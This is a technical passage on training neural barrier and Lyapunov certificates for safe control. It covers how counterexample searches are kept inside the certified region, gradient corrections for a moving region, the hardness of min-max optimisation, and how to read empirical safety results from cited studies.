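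*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) found a much larger gap when the two attacks were bounded pixel noise and spatial distortion. The classifier withstood both attacks on 28.0% of images after average training and on 40.8% after worst-case training. Accuracy against distortion was nearly the same, at 54.4% and 53.7%, but accuracy against pixel noise was 30.1% after average training and 45.0% after worst-case training. Average training had produced good accuracy against one attack and poor accuracy against the other, and a plain mean over the peaks of U carries the same risk.

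These results support giving the worst maximum more weight, but they don't support training on one state at a time. In worst-case training on images, each step finds the worst attack for each image in a batch, then averages over the batch. The nearest equivalent for a certificate would be to divide C into parts, find the worst state in each part and average the gradients at those states.

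## How the search is kept inside the certified region

The step condition applies only to states in C. With a valid certificate, the machine never visits a state outside C, so a positive U there does not refute the certificate. Suppose the closed loop multiplies a one-number state by 0.9 at each step and h(s) = 1 − s², so C is the interval from −1 to 1. Then U(s) = 0.81s² − 1, which is at most −0.19 in C, and the certificate is valid. But U is about 0.17 at s = 1.2 and grows further out, so an unconstrained search would report a violation from almost any starting point.

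Training against such false counterexamples can make the task impossible. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V falls at every step and so proves that the machine settles at a target state. The certified region is the set of states where V is below some threshold ρ, so ρ − V plays the role of h. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box chosen in advance. Yang and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, and their search found counterexamples throughout training. Requiring V to fall only inside the certified region gave them a controller that a verifier accepted after 1.1 hours.

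A designer can check whether a state is a genuine counterexample by evaluating h and U once each, and so can always discard false alarms after the search. The difficulty is making the search end at genuine counterexamples, preferably the worst one.

The available methods differ on a second system, f(s) = 1.1s with the same h. Here U(s) = 1.21s² − 1, so every state in C more than 0.909 from zero is a counterexample. The worst-case states are s = ±1, where U = 0.21. U keeps rising outside C, so the search has to reach the boundary of C without crossing it.

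### Rejecting states outside

Luo and Ma use their sampler's acceptance test to keep candidates in C. They subtract 1,000 times an indicator from the logarithm of the density, where the indicator is 1 outside C and 0 inside. The same formula multiplies U by 30, so leaving C lowers the log density as much as a drop of about 33 in U would, and the test almost never accepts such a move.

The indicator in the printed formula is reversed. It equals 1 for states inside C, which would drive the candidates out of C, but according to the text the sampler should reject states outside C. The appendix also gives the constraint as h(s) ≤ 1 instead of h(s) ≥ 0. Luo and Ma's h is below 1 at every state, so the printed constraint would exclude no states. Both are presumably misprints.

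Even with the right sign, the indicator cannot bring a candidate back once it is outside C, because the indicator's gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary. Candidates often end up outside because each update of φ moves the boundary. The current and proposed states then usually have the same penalty, which cancels in the acceptance test, so the candidate climbs U. With f(s) = 1.1s, that takes it further from C. Luo and Ma therefore suspend the sampler for these candidates and use gradient descent to return them to C.

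Rejection also slows the search near the edge. With a weight of 30 on U and a step size of 0.001, about nine in ten proposals from a candidate at s = 0.986 would fall outside C.

### Weighting the constraint

A standard way to handle a constraint is to add it to the objective with a weight ν ≥ 0 and then search without restriction. In the example, the sum is

U(s) + νh(s) = (1.21 − ν)s² + ν − 1

No fixed weight ν makes s = ±1 the only maximizers of the sum. If ν is below 1.21, the sum grows without limit as s moves away from zero, so the search diverges. If ν is above 1.21, the maximum is at s = 0, where U = −1 and the condition holds by the widest margin. If ν is exactly 1.21, the sum is 0.21 everywhere and its gradient is zero, so the search stays wherever it starts.

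The weight ν = 1.21 is still useful for a proof. Inside C, νh is never negative, so U + νh is at least as large as U, and its maximum over all states is an upper bound on U over C. With ν = 1.21 this bound is 0.21, which is the true maximum of U over C. Control theorists use such weights in the S-procedure, which, as Yang and colleagues note, decides whether a polynomial inequality holds over a region defined by other polynomial inequalities.

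Luo and Ma's derivation chooses, for each state s, the ν that makes the sum smallest. Inside C this leaves U unchanged, and outside C the sum falls without limit as ν grows, so the constraint holds exactly. But a search then has to adjust s and ν together. With plain gradient steps, the pair in the example circles around s = 1 and ν = 1.21 and does not settle. While s is outside C, ν rises until s moves back in. Then ν falls and s leaves again.

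A one-sided penalty avoids this. It subtracts λ times max(0, −h(s)) from U, which changes nothing inside C. In the example, any λ above 1.21 puts the maxima at s = ±1, and any λ below 1.21 lets the search leave C as before. The designer doesn't know this threshold in advance, and it shifts whenever φ changes. A very large λ will probably exceed the threshold, but it can make the search overshoot. With λ = 100, the slope just outside s = 1 is about −198, compared with 2.4 just inside. One uphill step with a learning rate of 0.01 would move a candidate from just outside s = 1 to about s = −0.98, almost the full width of the region.

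### Taking the smaller of U and h

The search can instead maximise min(U(s), h(s)). This minimum is positive exactly when U(s) and h(s) are both positive, meaning that s violates the condition and lies strictly inside C. Outside C, wherever h is smaller than U, increasing the minimum means increasing h, which moves s back towards C.

In the example, U rises towards the edge while h falls, and the two meet at s = ±0.951, where both equal 0.095. These states are counterexamples, but their violation is less than half of the worst one. Multiplying h by a constant brings the answer closer to the edge. With a factor of 10, the search ends at s = ±0.991, where U = 0.187, and with a factor of 100 it reaches U = 0.207. Large factors make the slope outside the region steep again, as a large λ does. A designer can also start from the unscaled result and climb U alone, stopping at the boundary.

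Recent work on neural Lyapunov functions uses this form, partly because of what verifiers accept. The verifier α,β-CROWN proves that an inequality holds at every point of a box, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain. A region that depends on a neural network is not a box. Yang and colleagues therefore require every state in the box either to satisfy the condition or to lie outside the region. Their violation function is

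ReLU(min(ReLU(F) + c₀H, ρ − V))

Here F is positive where V fails to fall fast enough, H measures how far the next state lies outside the box, and c₀ is a weight. H is needed because the certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, so the machine could leave the region through a side of the box.

Including the sides of the box in the boundary allows a larger certified region. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a two-number state shrinks by 10% at each step and V is its squared length. The earlier approach certifies only the largest disc inside the square box, which covers 79% of the box, while theirs certifies the whole square. To keep candidates in the box, the search only has to clip each coordinate to its range after every step.

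The two ReLUs make the formula flat over much of the box, though they do not affect whether the condition holds. The outer one makes the formula zero, with zero gradient, at every state that is not a counterexample, so a gradient climb that starts there never moves. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops the outer ReLU, so a candidate outside the region can follow the gradient of ρ − V back in. The paper keeps the inner ReLU, which still makes the function flat wherever the condition holds inside the region.

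Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, work in continuous time and use no ReLU in their search. They maximise the smallest of three terms: the rate at which V changes, c − V and V − c′. The second term keeps the search in the region V ≤ c. The third excludes a small neighbourhood of the target state, where their network cannot avoid slight violations.

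The effect of the ReLUs is easy to calculate for f(s) = 1.1s. Suppose a climb starts at a random state between −2 and 2 and takes small steps:

| Function the search maximises | Starts that lead to a counterexample |
|---|---|
| ReLU(min(ReLU(U), h)) | 4.5% |
| min(ReLU(U), h) | 55% |
| min(U, h) | all except s = 0 |

With the first function, the search succeeds only from starts that are already counterexamples, and the climb just increases the violation. Yang and colleagues still trained controllers that passed verification, which suggests that large batches of random starts can make up for the flat areas.

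Keeping the search inside the certified region gets harder as the region shrinks relative to the box. Shi and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues' controller for a lidar-guided quadrotor with eight state variables has a certified region with a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹. The box has a volume of about 10⁻³, so a random state from it lands in the region about once in 150,000 tries. With Shi and colleagues' own controller, a random state lands in the region about once in 900 tries.

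In Li and colleagues' experiments, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain even for a cart balancing a pole, which has only four state variables. They consider plain random sampling infeasible in such cases. In the first stage of training, they take random points and use gradient descent to reduce ReLU(V − c), which is zero inside the region and positive outside. This produces states inside the region even when it is small, provided that the gradient of V leads there.

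### Searching only the boundary

Liu and colleagues work in continuous time, so they search only the boundary of C. In the example, this search would find the two worst-case states immediately because they make up the boundary. But the example moves in discrete steps, where a boundary search isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. In the cubic example, U is −0.99 at both ends of C, and a boundary search would miss the counterexamples inside.

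Their search has four steps:

1. Find starting states on the boundary by intersecting it with short line segments.
2. At each state, compute the gradient G of U and remove the part that points across the boundary. This leaves P = G − (G · n)n, where n is the gradient of h scaled to length 1.
3. Move a short distance along P.
4. Return to the boundary by gradient descent on |h|, then repeat from step 2.

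The segments in step 1 must be short enough that the boundary looks almost flat at their scale, so that the crossing points are spread nearly evenly over the boundary. The method comes from Narayanan and Niyogi. The number of times it evaluates h depends on the boundary's curvature and the accuracy required, but not on the number of state variables. Liu and colleagues assume a limit on the curvature and do not measure it.

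A disc illustrates steps 2 to 4. Let h = 1 − x² − y², so the boundary is the unit circle. Suppose the candidate is at (0.6, 0.8) and G = (1, 0). Removing the part of G that is perpendicular to the circle leaves P = (0.64, −0.48). A move of 0.1P takes the candidate to (0.664, 0.752), which is 0.0032 outside the circle. This error grows with the square of the step length, so short steps keep it small.

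The correction in step 4 can make the error larger. As printed, it repeatedly subtracts 0.01 times the gradient of |h| until the candidates converge. But the slope of |h| does not shrink near the boundary. On the circle it is about 2, so every correction moves the candidate by about 0.02. The candidate jumps from 0.003 outside the circle to 0.017 inside and back, and never converges. Liu and colleagues call their scheme "good enough", which is reasonable if U changes little over such distances. A better correction moves the candidate by |h| divided by the length of the gradient. Here, one such correction lands within 0.00001 of the circle.

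A digital controller complicates the argument for searching only the boundary, because it reads the state at intervals and the machine could cross the boundary between two readings. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues let the safety filter act as soon as the next step would otherwise cross the boundary. The filter therefore acts at states slightly inside C that the search has not checked, although U's values there are close to those on the boundary if U varies smoothly. Liu and colleagues also mention a stricter condition that limits how fast h may fall at every state. It gives smoother control but would require searching the whole domain.

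Kranzlmüller and colleagues cover the boundary with small sets instead of moving points along it, so there are no candidates that could drift off it. For each set, they compute bounds on the gradient of h and on the rate at which h changes along the motion. When the total loss over all the sets reaches zero, the certificate is valid.

### Corners, flat spots and thin regions

The gradient of h does not always give a direction back to C or along its boundary. Liu and colleagues' region contains the states that meet several conditions at once, so its h is the smallest of several functions. Where two of these functions tie for smallest on the boundary, the boundary has a corner with two different normal directions.

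At a corner, a search that uses the perpendicular of only one side can get stuck. Let C be a square with its top right corner at (1, 1), and let U = y − x. A candidate moving up the right side reaches the corner and should then turn left along the top, where U keeps rising. If the software uses the perpendicular of the right side, it removes only the horizontal part of the gradient, and the candidate steps upwards out of the square. The correction returns it to the corner, and the cycle repeats. Comparing the uphill directions along both sides would let the candidate leave the corner along the top.

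Corners also violate the boundary sampling's assumption that curvature is limited. This matters less, because the segments are only about 0.0015 long and the bias is confined to a strip of about that width.

*Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) rounds the region's corners by combining several constraints into one smooth function with a softmax. If a verifier finds a counterexample on the rounded boundary, the method adds a flat cut, slightly tilted and shifted inwards, to remove that state from the region. It then builds a new smooth function that includes the cut as a constraint, and repeats the process until the condition holds or it reaches a maximum number of cuts. This repair shrinks the region, whereas training φ can also reshape it.

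Flat spots in h are harder to notice. If h has a hill outside C whose top is below zero, stray states that climb it will stop there and never reach C. Flat spots can also make a state seem closer to the boundary than it is. Suppose h = x³, so that C is the half-line x ≥ 0. At x = −0.1, |h| is only 0.001, so a test that accepts any state with |h| below 0.01 would treat this state as lying on the boundary, although it is 0.1 away. The gradient there is only 0.03, so further corrections hardly move it. Dividing |h| by the length of the gradient gives an estimated distance of 0.033, which is still too small but is above the 0.01 tolerance.

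Very steep slopes can instead make corrections too large. On Luo and Ma's pendulum tasks, the handwritten term B makes h fall by about 67 per radian once the pole passes its limit of 1.5 radians. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single correction would move the pole by about 0.67 radians. If the region is thinner than that, the candidate can jump over it.

When C consists of several separate pieces, taking small steps with rejection keeps a candidate in the piece where it started, and so does following the boundary. Methods that return stray candidates to C can reach other pieces if some candidates start outside C. For example, if h(s) = (s² − 1)(4 − s²), C consists of the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. A candidate that starts in the gap between them and follows h uphill reaches the left piece if it starts below zero and the right piece if it starts above zero. At exactly zero, the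 gradient is zero and the candidate doesn't move. Drawing starting states from the whole domain therefore reaches both pieces, while starting only near states the machine has already visited may leave one of them unsearched.

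## How a moving certified region changes the training gradient

When the set of allowed states doesn't change, training can hold the worst-case state fixed and differentiate U there. For a certificate, the allowed set is the certified region C, and every update of φ moves its boundary. If the worst-case state lies on that boundary, the gradient computed with the state held fixed can point the wrong way.

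With f(s) = 1.1s as before and h(s) = φ − s², the single parameter φ sets the size of the region C. C runs from −√φ to √φ, and U(s) = −h(1.1s) = 1.21s² − φ. U is largest at the two ends, where s² = φ, so the worst violation is M(φ) = 0.21φ. Its slope in φ is 0.21, so training should make the region smaller.

With the state held fixed, the slope of U in φ is −1, so training enlarges the region. From φ = 1, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives φ = 1.1. This step lowers U at s = 1 from 0.21 to 0.11, but it also moves the ends of the region out to ±1.049, where U is 0.231. The next search finds this larger violation, and training enlarges the region again. Averaging over more candidate states doesn't help, because the slope is −1 at every state.

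### The multiplier

Luo and Ma correct the gradient with the same weighted sum of U and h as in the constrained search. This sum is the Lagrangian, and its weight ν ≥ 0 is the multiplier:

L(s, ν; φ) = U(s) + νh(s)

At a constrained maximum s*, two conditions hold. The product νh(s*) is zero, and the gradient of L with respect to s is zero. Applying the envelope theorem to L instead of U gives

∇M(φ) = ∇_φ U(φ, s*) + ν∇_φ h(φ, s*)

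If s* lies in the interior of C, h(s*) is positive, so ν = 0 and the gradient is the same as for a fixed set. If s* lies on the boundary, ∇_s U and ν∇_s h must cancel, so they have equal lengths and

ν = |∇_s U| / |∇_s h|

The extra term also follows from the movement of the boundary. Suppose φ is a single number and rises by a small amount δ. Then h at s* rises by δ(∂h/∂φ). Since h falls at rate |∇_s h| per unit of distance outwards, the boundary moves out by δ(∂h/∂φ)/|∇_s h|. U rises outwards at rate |∇_s U|, so this movement raises the maximum by δν(∂h/∂φ).

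In the example, at φ = 1 and s = 1, the slopes in s have lengths 2.42 and 2, so ν = 2.42/2 = 1.21. The slope of h in φ is 1, and −1 + 1.21 = 0.21, as expected.

The two terms correspond to two ways of repairing a counterexample. A step against the first term raises h at the next state, to bring that state into the region. A step against the second lowers h at s*, to put s* outside the region. For the contracting system f(s) = 0.9s, the first term is still −1 but ν is 0.81, so the total is −0.19 and training enlarges the region. Only the multiplier ν distinguishes this system, which can have a larger region, from the one that needs a smaller region.

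Luo and Ma point out that updating the policy requires no such term, because h does not depend on the policy's parameters. C therefore stays fixed while the policy changes. If f(s) = θs and h(s) = 1 − s², the worst violation is θ² − 1, at s = ±1. Its slope in θ is 2θ, the same as the slope of U at the fixed state s = 1. When θ = 1.1, a search that stops early at s = 0.9 gives a slope of 1.78, which has the right sign but is smaller than the correct value of 2.2.

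### Where the formula fails

The formula requires U and h to be differentiable in both the state and φ, and s* to be an exact worst-case state. If s* is on the boundary, ∇_s h must also be non-zero there. If h is the minimum of several functions and s* is at a corner, each function that equals zero there needs its own multiplier. If several states tie for the worst, the conditions hold at each of them, and C stays bounded, then M changes in any direction at the largest of the rates the formula gives for those states.

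The formula is very sensitive to errors in s*. In the example, a search that stops 0.001 short of the boundary, at s = 0.999, returns a state with h = 0.002. That state is in the interior, so ν = 0 and the gradient changes sign, from 0.21 to −1. Luo and Ma's noisy candidates will almost never land exactly on h = 0, and the paper gives no tolerance for treating a nearby candidate as a boundary state.

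A tolerance would be easy to add by using the ratio whenever h is below some small value. Near a true interior peak, ∇_s U is almost zero, so the ratio would be harmless there. But a candidate that is still climbing along the boundary needs another correction. At the top of the unit disc, with h = 1 − x² − y² and ∇_s U = (1, 0), the ratio is ½ even though moving the boundary outwards would not change U to first order. A safer choice is

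ν = max(0, −∇_s U · ∇_s h / |∇_s h|²)

which counts only the part of ∇_s U that points straight out of the region. At the top of the disc it gives 0, and at an exact maximum it agrees with the original formula.

Liu and colleagues search a boundary that moves with the parameters, but their printed update differentiates the violation at fixed counterexamples and has no multiplier term to account for that movement. They say training should use the gradient at the exact worst-case state, which would be correct only if the boundary stayed still. In continuous time, omitting the multiplier term can make the computed gradient zero when the true gradient is not. Suppose s grows at rate 0.1s and h = φ − s². Then ḣ = −0.2s², so U = 0.2s², and its slope in φ at a fixed state is 0. On the boundary, however, s² = φ, so U = 0.2φ and the true slope is 0.2.

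In continuous time, U depends on the slope of h, and adding a constant to h moves the boundary without changing any slope. In a search confined to the boundary, U may also rise towards the interior, so ν can be negative and the designer should drop the max with 0. Even so, the trained quadcopter certificate satisfied the condition at 99% of sampled boundary states. A network can also lower U by changing the slope of h at a counterexample, and the fixed-state gradient captures that.

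The ratio also fails where ∇_s h is zero on the boundary. Sometimes this happens only because of how the designer wrote h. The function (φ − s²)³ defines the same region as φ − s², but its slopes in s and φ are both zero at the boundary, so the formula becomes infinity times zero. The worst violation is still (0.21φ)³, which has a finite slope. In other cases, M itself is not differentiable.

### When a new piece of region appears

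Let f(s) = 0.5s, and let h(s) be the larger of 1 − s² and φ − (s − 3)². While φ is negative, C is the interval from −1 to 1 and the maximum of U over C is −0.75, so the certificate is valid. When φ reaches 0, the single state s = 3 joins C. Its next state is 1.5, where h = −1.25, so the maximum jumps from −0.75 to 1.25. At φ = 0.01, the maximum is 1.40.

M is flat in φ until the jump, so its gradient cannot be used to predict the jump. At the jump, h has a local maximum of exactly zero at s = 3, so ∇_s h = 0 there and the multiplier is undefined. Training that raises h outside the region to gain volume would increase φ and cause this kind of jump.

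The smoothed maximum, F, averages over C and does not jump, because a new piece has no volume when it first appears. But its gradient then has to account for the volume that enters or leaves as φ changes:

∇F = ∫ p(s)∇_φ U ds + (1/τ) ∫ p(s)∇_φ h / |∇_s h| dA

The first integral, over C, is the usual mean gradient, where p is proportional to exp(τU). The second is over the boundary, where dA is an element of its area. The quotient ∇_φ h / |∇_s h| is how fast the boundary moves outwards as each parameter changes.

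For f(s) = 1.1s with φ = 1 and τ = 30, the first integral is −1 and the second is 1.19. Their sum is 0.19, compared with a true slope of 0.21 for the maximum. As τ grows, the samples concentrate near the boundary, and the second integral (the boundary term) approaches the multiplier ν = 1.21. The plain mean of the candidates' gradients omits the boundary term, however many candidates there are.

A designer could estimate the boundary term from the candidates already in memory. Those with h between 0 and a small ε form a thin layer along the boundary. The designer would multiply each one's ∇_φ h by 1/(τε), add the results, and divide by the size of the whole population. With ε = 0.001, about 3.5% of true samples would fall in the layer, and the estimate would be about 1.17. This method avoids deciding whether any state is exactly on the boundary, but it relies on the candidates being close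 to true samples.

### Cutting violations by shrinking the region

With the correct gradient, training on f(s) = 1.1s reduces φ until the region is the single state s = 0. This result is correct but useless, because no larger region is valid for that system. Training can also shrink a region that was already valid. Suppose f(s) = s³ and h(s) = φ − s². The worst value of U is φ³ − φ, which is at most 0 for every φ up to 1, so the whole interval from −1 to 1 can be certified. But φ³ − φ is lowest at φ = 0.577, so continuing to minimise it after the violation is gone leads to the smaller interval from −0.76 to 0.76.

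Luo and Ma's remedy is to penalise losing states that the previous certificate covered. The penalty is the average of ReLU(ĥ(s) − h(s)) over the state space, where ĥ is the previous certificate and h is the new one. When it is zero, h is at least ĥ everywhere, so the new region contains the old one. The penalty is stricter than containment requires, because it also discourages lowering h deep inside the region, where the state would remain certified anyway.

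The penalty has a weight of 0.001. In the s³ example, with φ = 1 in the previous round, that weight would move the best φ only from 0.5774 to 0.5776. A penalty this small mostly affects the choice between certificates whose worst violations are nearly the same. In this example, stopping once the maximum is safely below zero would protect the region far better.

As evidence, Luo and Ma plot the region at successive stages of training on Move, a task in which a cart has to travel sideways without dropping its pole. The region grows without getting stuck, which they credit to the penalty. But the dynamics model also becomes more certain during training, which they say enlarges the region too, and they report no run without the penalty.

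Liu and colleagues report such a comparison. In the sign convention used here, their term sums sigmoid(−h(s)) over a set of sampled states. The sigmoid is close to 1 far outside the region, close to 0 deep inside, and steepest at the boundary, so the term mainly raises h at states near the boundary, which brings them into the region. They trained the quadcopter certificate with several weights on this term, chose regions whose losses were within 0.05 of each other, and estimated each region's volume from 2.5 million random states.

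| Weight on the volume term | Volume (% of domain) | Random states inside (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00572 | 143 |
| 10 | 0.00836 | 209 |
| 50 | 0.0134 | 335 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 478 |

The volume grows by a factor of 3.3, and the increase is much larger than the counting error. If the region grows evenly, it becomes only about 13% wider in each of its ten dimensions. The table has one region for each weight, so it does not show how much volume varies between training runs.

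On a simpler cart-and-pole problem, Liu and colleagues could compute the largest possible region for comparison, and the learned region reached 95% of its volume. On the quadcopter, they examined one two-dimensional slice and found that model predictive control (which plans ahead at every step) could keep the machine safe when it started from states outside the learned region. They explain that their term encourages the region to grow only at scattered points and may leave parts of the boundary unaffected.

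Volume alone is a poor measure of a certificate. The hand-designed barrier function in the same study had a region about 54 times as large as the learned one's, but at 21% of its boundary states no allowed input could satisfy the condition.

### Constraints over a set that depends on the solution

In a semi-infinite program, the set of states to check is fixed. When it depends on φ, as C does, mathematicians call the problem a generalised semi-infinite program. Harwood (2019), in *A note on generalized semi-infinite program bounding methods*, gives a small example in which the dependence matters. One has to make x as large as possible between −1 and 1, subject to

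(x − y)² ≥ 10 for every y between −1 and 1 with y ≤ 2x

Since (x − y)² is never more than 4, the condition fails whenever any such y exists. The only solutions are the values of x below −½, where the set has shrunk until no y is left to check. These solutions come arbitrarily close to −½ without including it, so there is no best one. With barrier certificates built like Luo and Ma's, the region cannot become empty because it always contains the starting state.

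The standard treatment, which Yang and colleagues use for their verifier, requires either U ≤ 0 or h ≤ 0 at every point in a fixed box, or equivalently min(U, h) ≤ 0. Harwood notes that for most problems in a certain class, this relaxation only adds the missing boundary of the solution set.

The multiplier remains even when the box is fixed. For f(s) = 1.1s and φ = 1, min(U, h) is largest at s = ±0.951, where U and h are equal and the minimum has a kink. There, the slope in φ is −1 for U and +1 for h. The correct slope is 0.095, the average of the two with weights 0.452 on U and 0.548 on h. The ratio of the weights is 1.21, the same ν as before. Software that differentiates whichever function is smaller at the returned state will give −1 or +1, depending on which side of the kink the search stopped.

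The moving set can also stop the method of keeping a list of past counterexamples from converging. Harwood gives an example that starts at x = 1. The worst violation is at y = 1, and excluding that y from the set requires x ≤ ½. At x = ½ the worst violation is at y = ½, which requires x ≤ ¼. x keeps halving towards 0 and never gets near −½. Harwood uses this example to refute a published claim that such a method converges, and concludes that a reliable method should add the minimiser of the either-or function instead. At x = 1 that minimiser is y = −1, which immediately requires x ≤ −½.

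Hu, Nie and Zhong (2025), in *A Global Approach for Generalized Semi-Infinte Programs with Polyhedral Parameter Sets*, describe a related problem. A counterexample found for one x may not belong to the set for another x, so enforcing the condition at that counterexample for every x can exclude the best solution. They replace the fixed counterexample with a function of x that equals it at the current x and stays inside the set as x changes. For the certificate h = φ − s², the function √φ does this for the counterexample s = 1, and the condition U(φ, √φ) ≤ 0 becomes 0.21φ ≤ 0. Hu and colleagues list robust safe control among their applications, but they assume polynomial functions and sets bounded by flat faces whose directions do not change with x. A region defined by a neural network satisfies neither assumption.

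### What min-max theory assumes

Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, study how to choose x to minimise the maximum of f(x, y) over all y with g(x, y) ≥ 0. In certificate training, x is φ, y is the state, f is U and g is h. They prove that the slopes of the maximum at x (its subdifferential) are exactly the weighted averages of the Lagrangian's gradients over all maximising y and their multipliers. This extends Luo and Ma's formula to cases where several states attain the maximum. With an accurate inner search, gradient descent using these slopes comes within ε of the optimum in O(1/ε²) steps.

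The theorems have five assumptions:

- The sets from which x and y come are non-empty, closed, bounded and convex.
- The gradients of f and g with respect to x are continuous.
- For every x, some y satisfies all the constraints strictly (Slater's condition).
- f and g are concave in y.
- The maximum is convex as a function of x.

Luo and Ma's certificate satisfies Slater's condition at the starting state. The last two assumptions generally fail for neural networks. If h were concave, C would be convex and could never gain a separate piece. But the multiplier formula can hold at a particular φ without these assumptions, as it does for f(s) = 1.1s, where U is convex in s.

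Goktas and Greenwald also show that omitting the constraint's gradient can make training converge to the wrong answer. Their example minimises over x the maximum over y of x² + y + 1, with x and y both between −1 and 1 and x + y ≤ 0. The best y is −x, so the maximum is x² − x + 1, which is lowest at x = ½. The gradient without the multiplier is 2x, so with small steps training converges to x = 0. The maximum there is 1, compared with ¾ at the true solution.

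The assumption that the maximum is convex is essential. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) proves that linear constraints linking x and y make the problem NP-hard even when f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Without the link, such problems are not NP-hard. A one-dimensional example shows how the difficulty arises. The function x² − 8y² is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, but the constraint y = x/2 turns it into −x², which is not convex.

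Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved the best-known hardness result for more general objectives in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. They assume that f has bounded slopes and a gradient that does not change abruptly, and that linear constraints bind both players jointly. They look only for an approximate local equilibrium, a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain more than ε by a small allowed move while the other stays still. For small enough moves such a pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. An algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient at chosen points needs a number of evaluations that is exponential in at least one of 1/ε, the dimension and the two smoothness bounds. Finding an approximate local minimum, by contrast, takes a number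 of evaluations proportional to 1/ε.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove the same kind of hardness for an objective that is quadratic in x and linear in y in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*. If each player has its own constraints, the problem is hard even when the objective is linear in each variable separately. Certificate training has this form because h(s) ≥ 0 restricts the search but does not stop the designer from choosing a φ that leaves the current state outside the certified region.

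The general problem would still be hard if the allowed set were fixed. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves PPAD-hardness when x and y range over a fixed box, and *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves an exponential lower bound on the number of evaluations for that case. The moving set matters most when f is concave in y but not convex in x. The second paper notes that this problem takes only polynomially many evaluations when the sets are fixed, so the hardness that Daskalakis and colleagues found there depends on the joint constraints.

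None of these hardness proofs constructs a barrier certificate, and a certificate's designer does not want a local equilibrium. In the example f(s) = 1.1s with φ between 0 and 2, the designer can lower U at any φ below 2 by raising φ while the state is held fixed, so the only equilibria are at φ = 2 and s = ±√2. The worst violation at φ = 2 is 0.42, the largest for any allowed φ.

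## What it shows when the search finds nothing

A search over states can refute a certificate but cannot prove one. A single state in C with U = 0.03 breaks the step condition, whatever U is elsewhere. If a thousand climbs all end at negative values, the highest of those values is only a lower bound on the maximum of U over C, and a proof needs an upper bound of zero or less. More climbs can raise the lower bound but cannot provide an upper bound. In the cubic example, a climb from s = −0.99 gives a lower bound of −0.99, while the true maximum is 0.479.

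A designer who reports that a certificate passed its tests may mean that the search found no failure, that no failure exists on the model, or that the real machine never fails. To show that no failure exists on the model, the designer needs a bound on U that covers every state in C. Extending that result to the machine also requires evidence that the model's predictions include what the machine actually does. A machine can run for years without failing even if a counterexample exists on the model, because it may never visit that state.

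### Zero violations in sixteen runs

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks, running each four times. Upright and Tilt use a motor-driven pendulum with two state variables, while Move and Swing use a cart carrying a pole, with four state variables. Three of the tasks reward the policy for going close to danger. Tilt, for example, rewards holding the pendulum near the largest angle at which the motor can still balance it, so a small overshoot makes it fall. CRABS visited no unsafe state in any of the 16 runs. The four methods they compared it with, three of them designed for safety, all had many violations.

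A machine can leave C without reaching an unsafe state, so the count of zero does not test the step condition directly. The count is also partly due to a check that CRABS makes while it gathers data. At each step it draws 100 actions from an exploration policy and takes one whose predicted next states all lie in C. If there is none, it uses the certified policy. The printed algorithm accepts any action with U ≤ 1, which would admit states outside C, but the appendix rejects every action with U above 0, so the 1 is presumably a misprint. The variant of CRABS with a hand-designed h had many violations, so the procedure needs a good certificate to work.

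The count of zero also excludes the training that produced the initial safe policy. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by running soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method with no safeguard against unsafe states.

Four runs without a violation are weak evidence that a fifth would have none. If each run of a task independently had a 53% chance of a violation, all four would be clean 5% of the time. Pooling all 16 runs, as if the tasks were equally risky, lowers the 53% to 17%. The comparison with the other methods is much stronger evidence, because they needed hundreds of violations to reach decent rewards.

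Luo and Ma say they can't give a formal guarantee because the min-max problem is non-convex and a neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate. When the search finds nothing, it may have missed a failure that exists in the model, and the model may also be an inaccurate description of the machine.

### Ninety-nine per cent of the boundary

Liu and colleagues tested their certificate for the ten-variable quadcopter more directly. They drew 10,000 random states on the boundary of C and found that 99.00% satisfied the condition. They also simulated 5,000 runs from random states in C, ending each run just after it reached the boundary. The share of runs that stayed inside C was 99.62% with only the safety filter, 99.62% with a standard stabilising controller, and 99.02% with a more aggressive version of that controller.

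They then ran a stronger search than the one used in training, with 10,000 candidates instead of 500 and 50 uphill steps instead of 20. It found a violation of 15.19. The paper gives the mean violation as 1.75, which must be the mean over failing states only, because if 99% of the boundary has U ≤ 0 and no state exceeds 15.19, the mean over the whole boundary is at most about 0.15. The worst violation found is therefore nearly nine times the mean among failing states, and the true maximum could be larger.

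These results refute the certificate on its own model, because the condition must hold at every boundary state and fails at about 100 of the 10,000 sampled. Liu and colleagues call the function "virtually non-saturating" and attribute the remaining failures to imperfect training or the limits of the network. They chose to give up formal guarantees because the most general exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, typically cannot handle more than six or seven state variables.

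Each simulated run covers one arrival at the boundary, but a machine in use may arrive there many times, so 99% is not the chance that the machine stays safe. If every arrival independently had a 0.38% chance of an exit from C, 100 arrivals would include at least one exit 32% of the time, or 63% of the time at the aggressive controller's rate of 0.98%. Real arrivals are not independent, and a controller that keeps pushing towards the same weak spot would do worse. However, Liu and colleagues expect that the machine will generally leave C without entering the unsafe set.

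The percentage of boundary states also weights each part of the boundary by its area, not by how often the machine goes there. That area depends on the units, because the state combines angles with angular speeds. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds would change the boundary's proportions, and therefore the percentage, without changing the machine.

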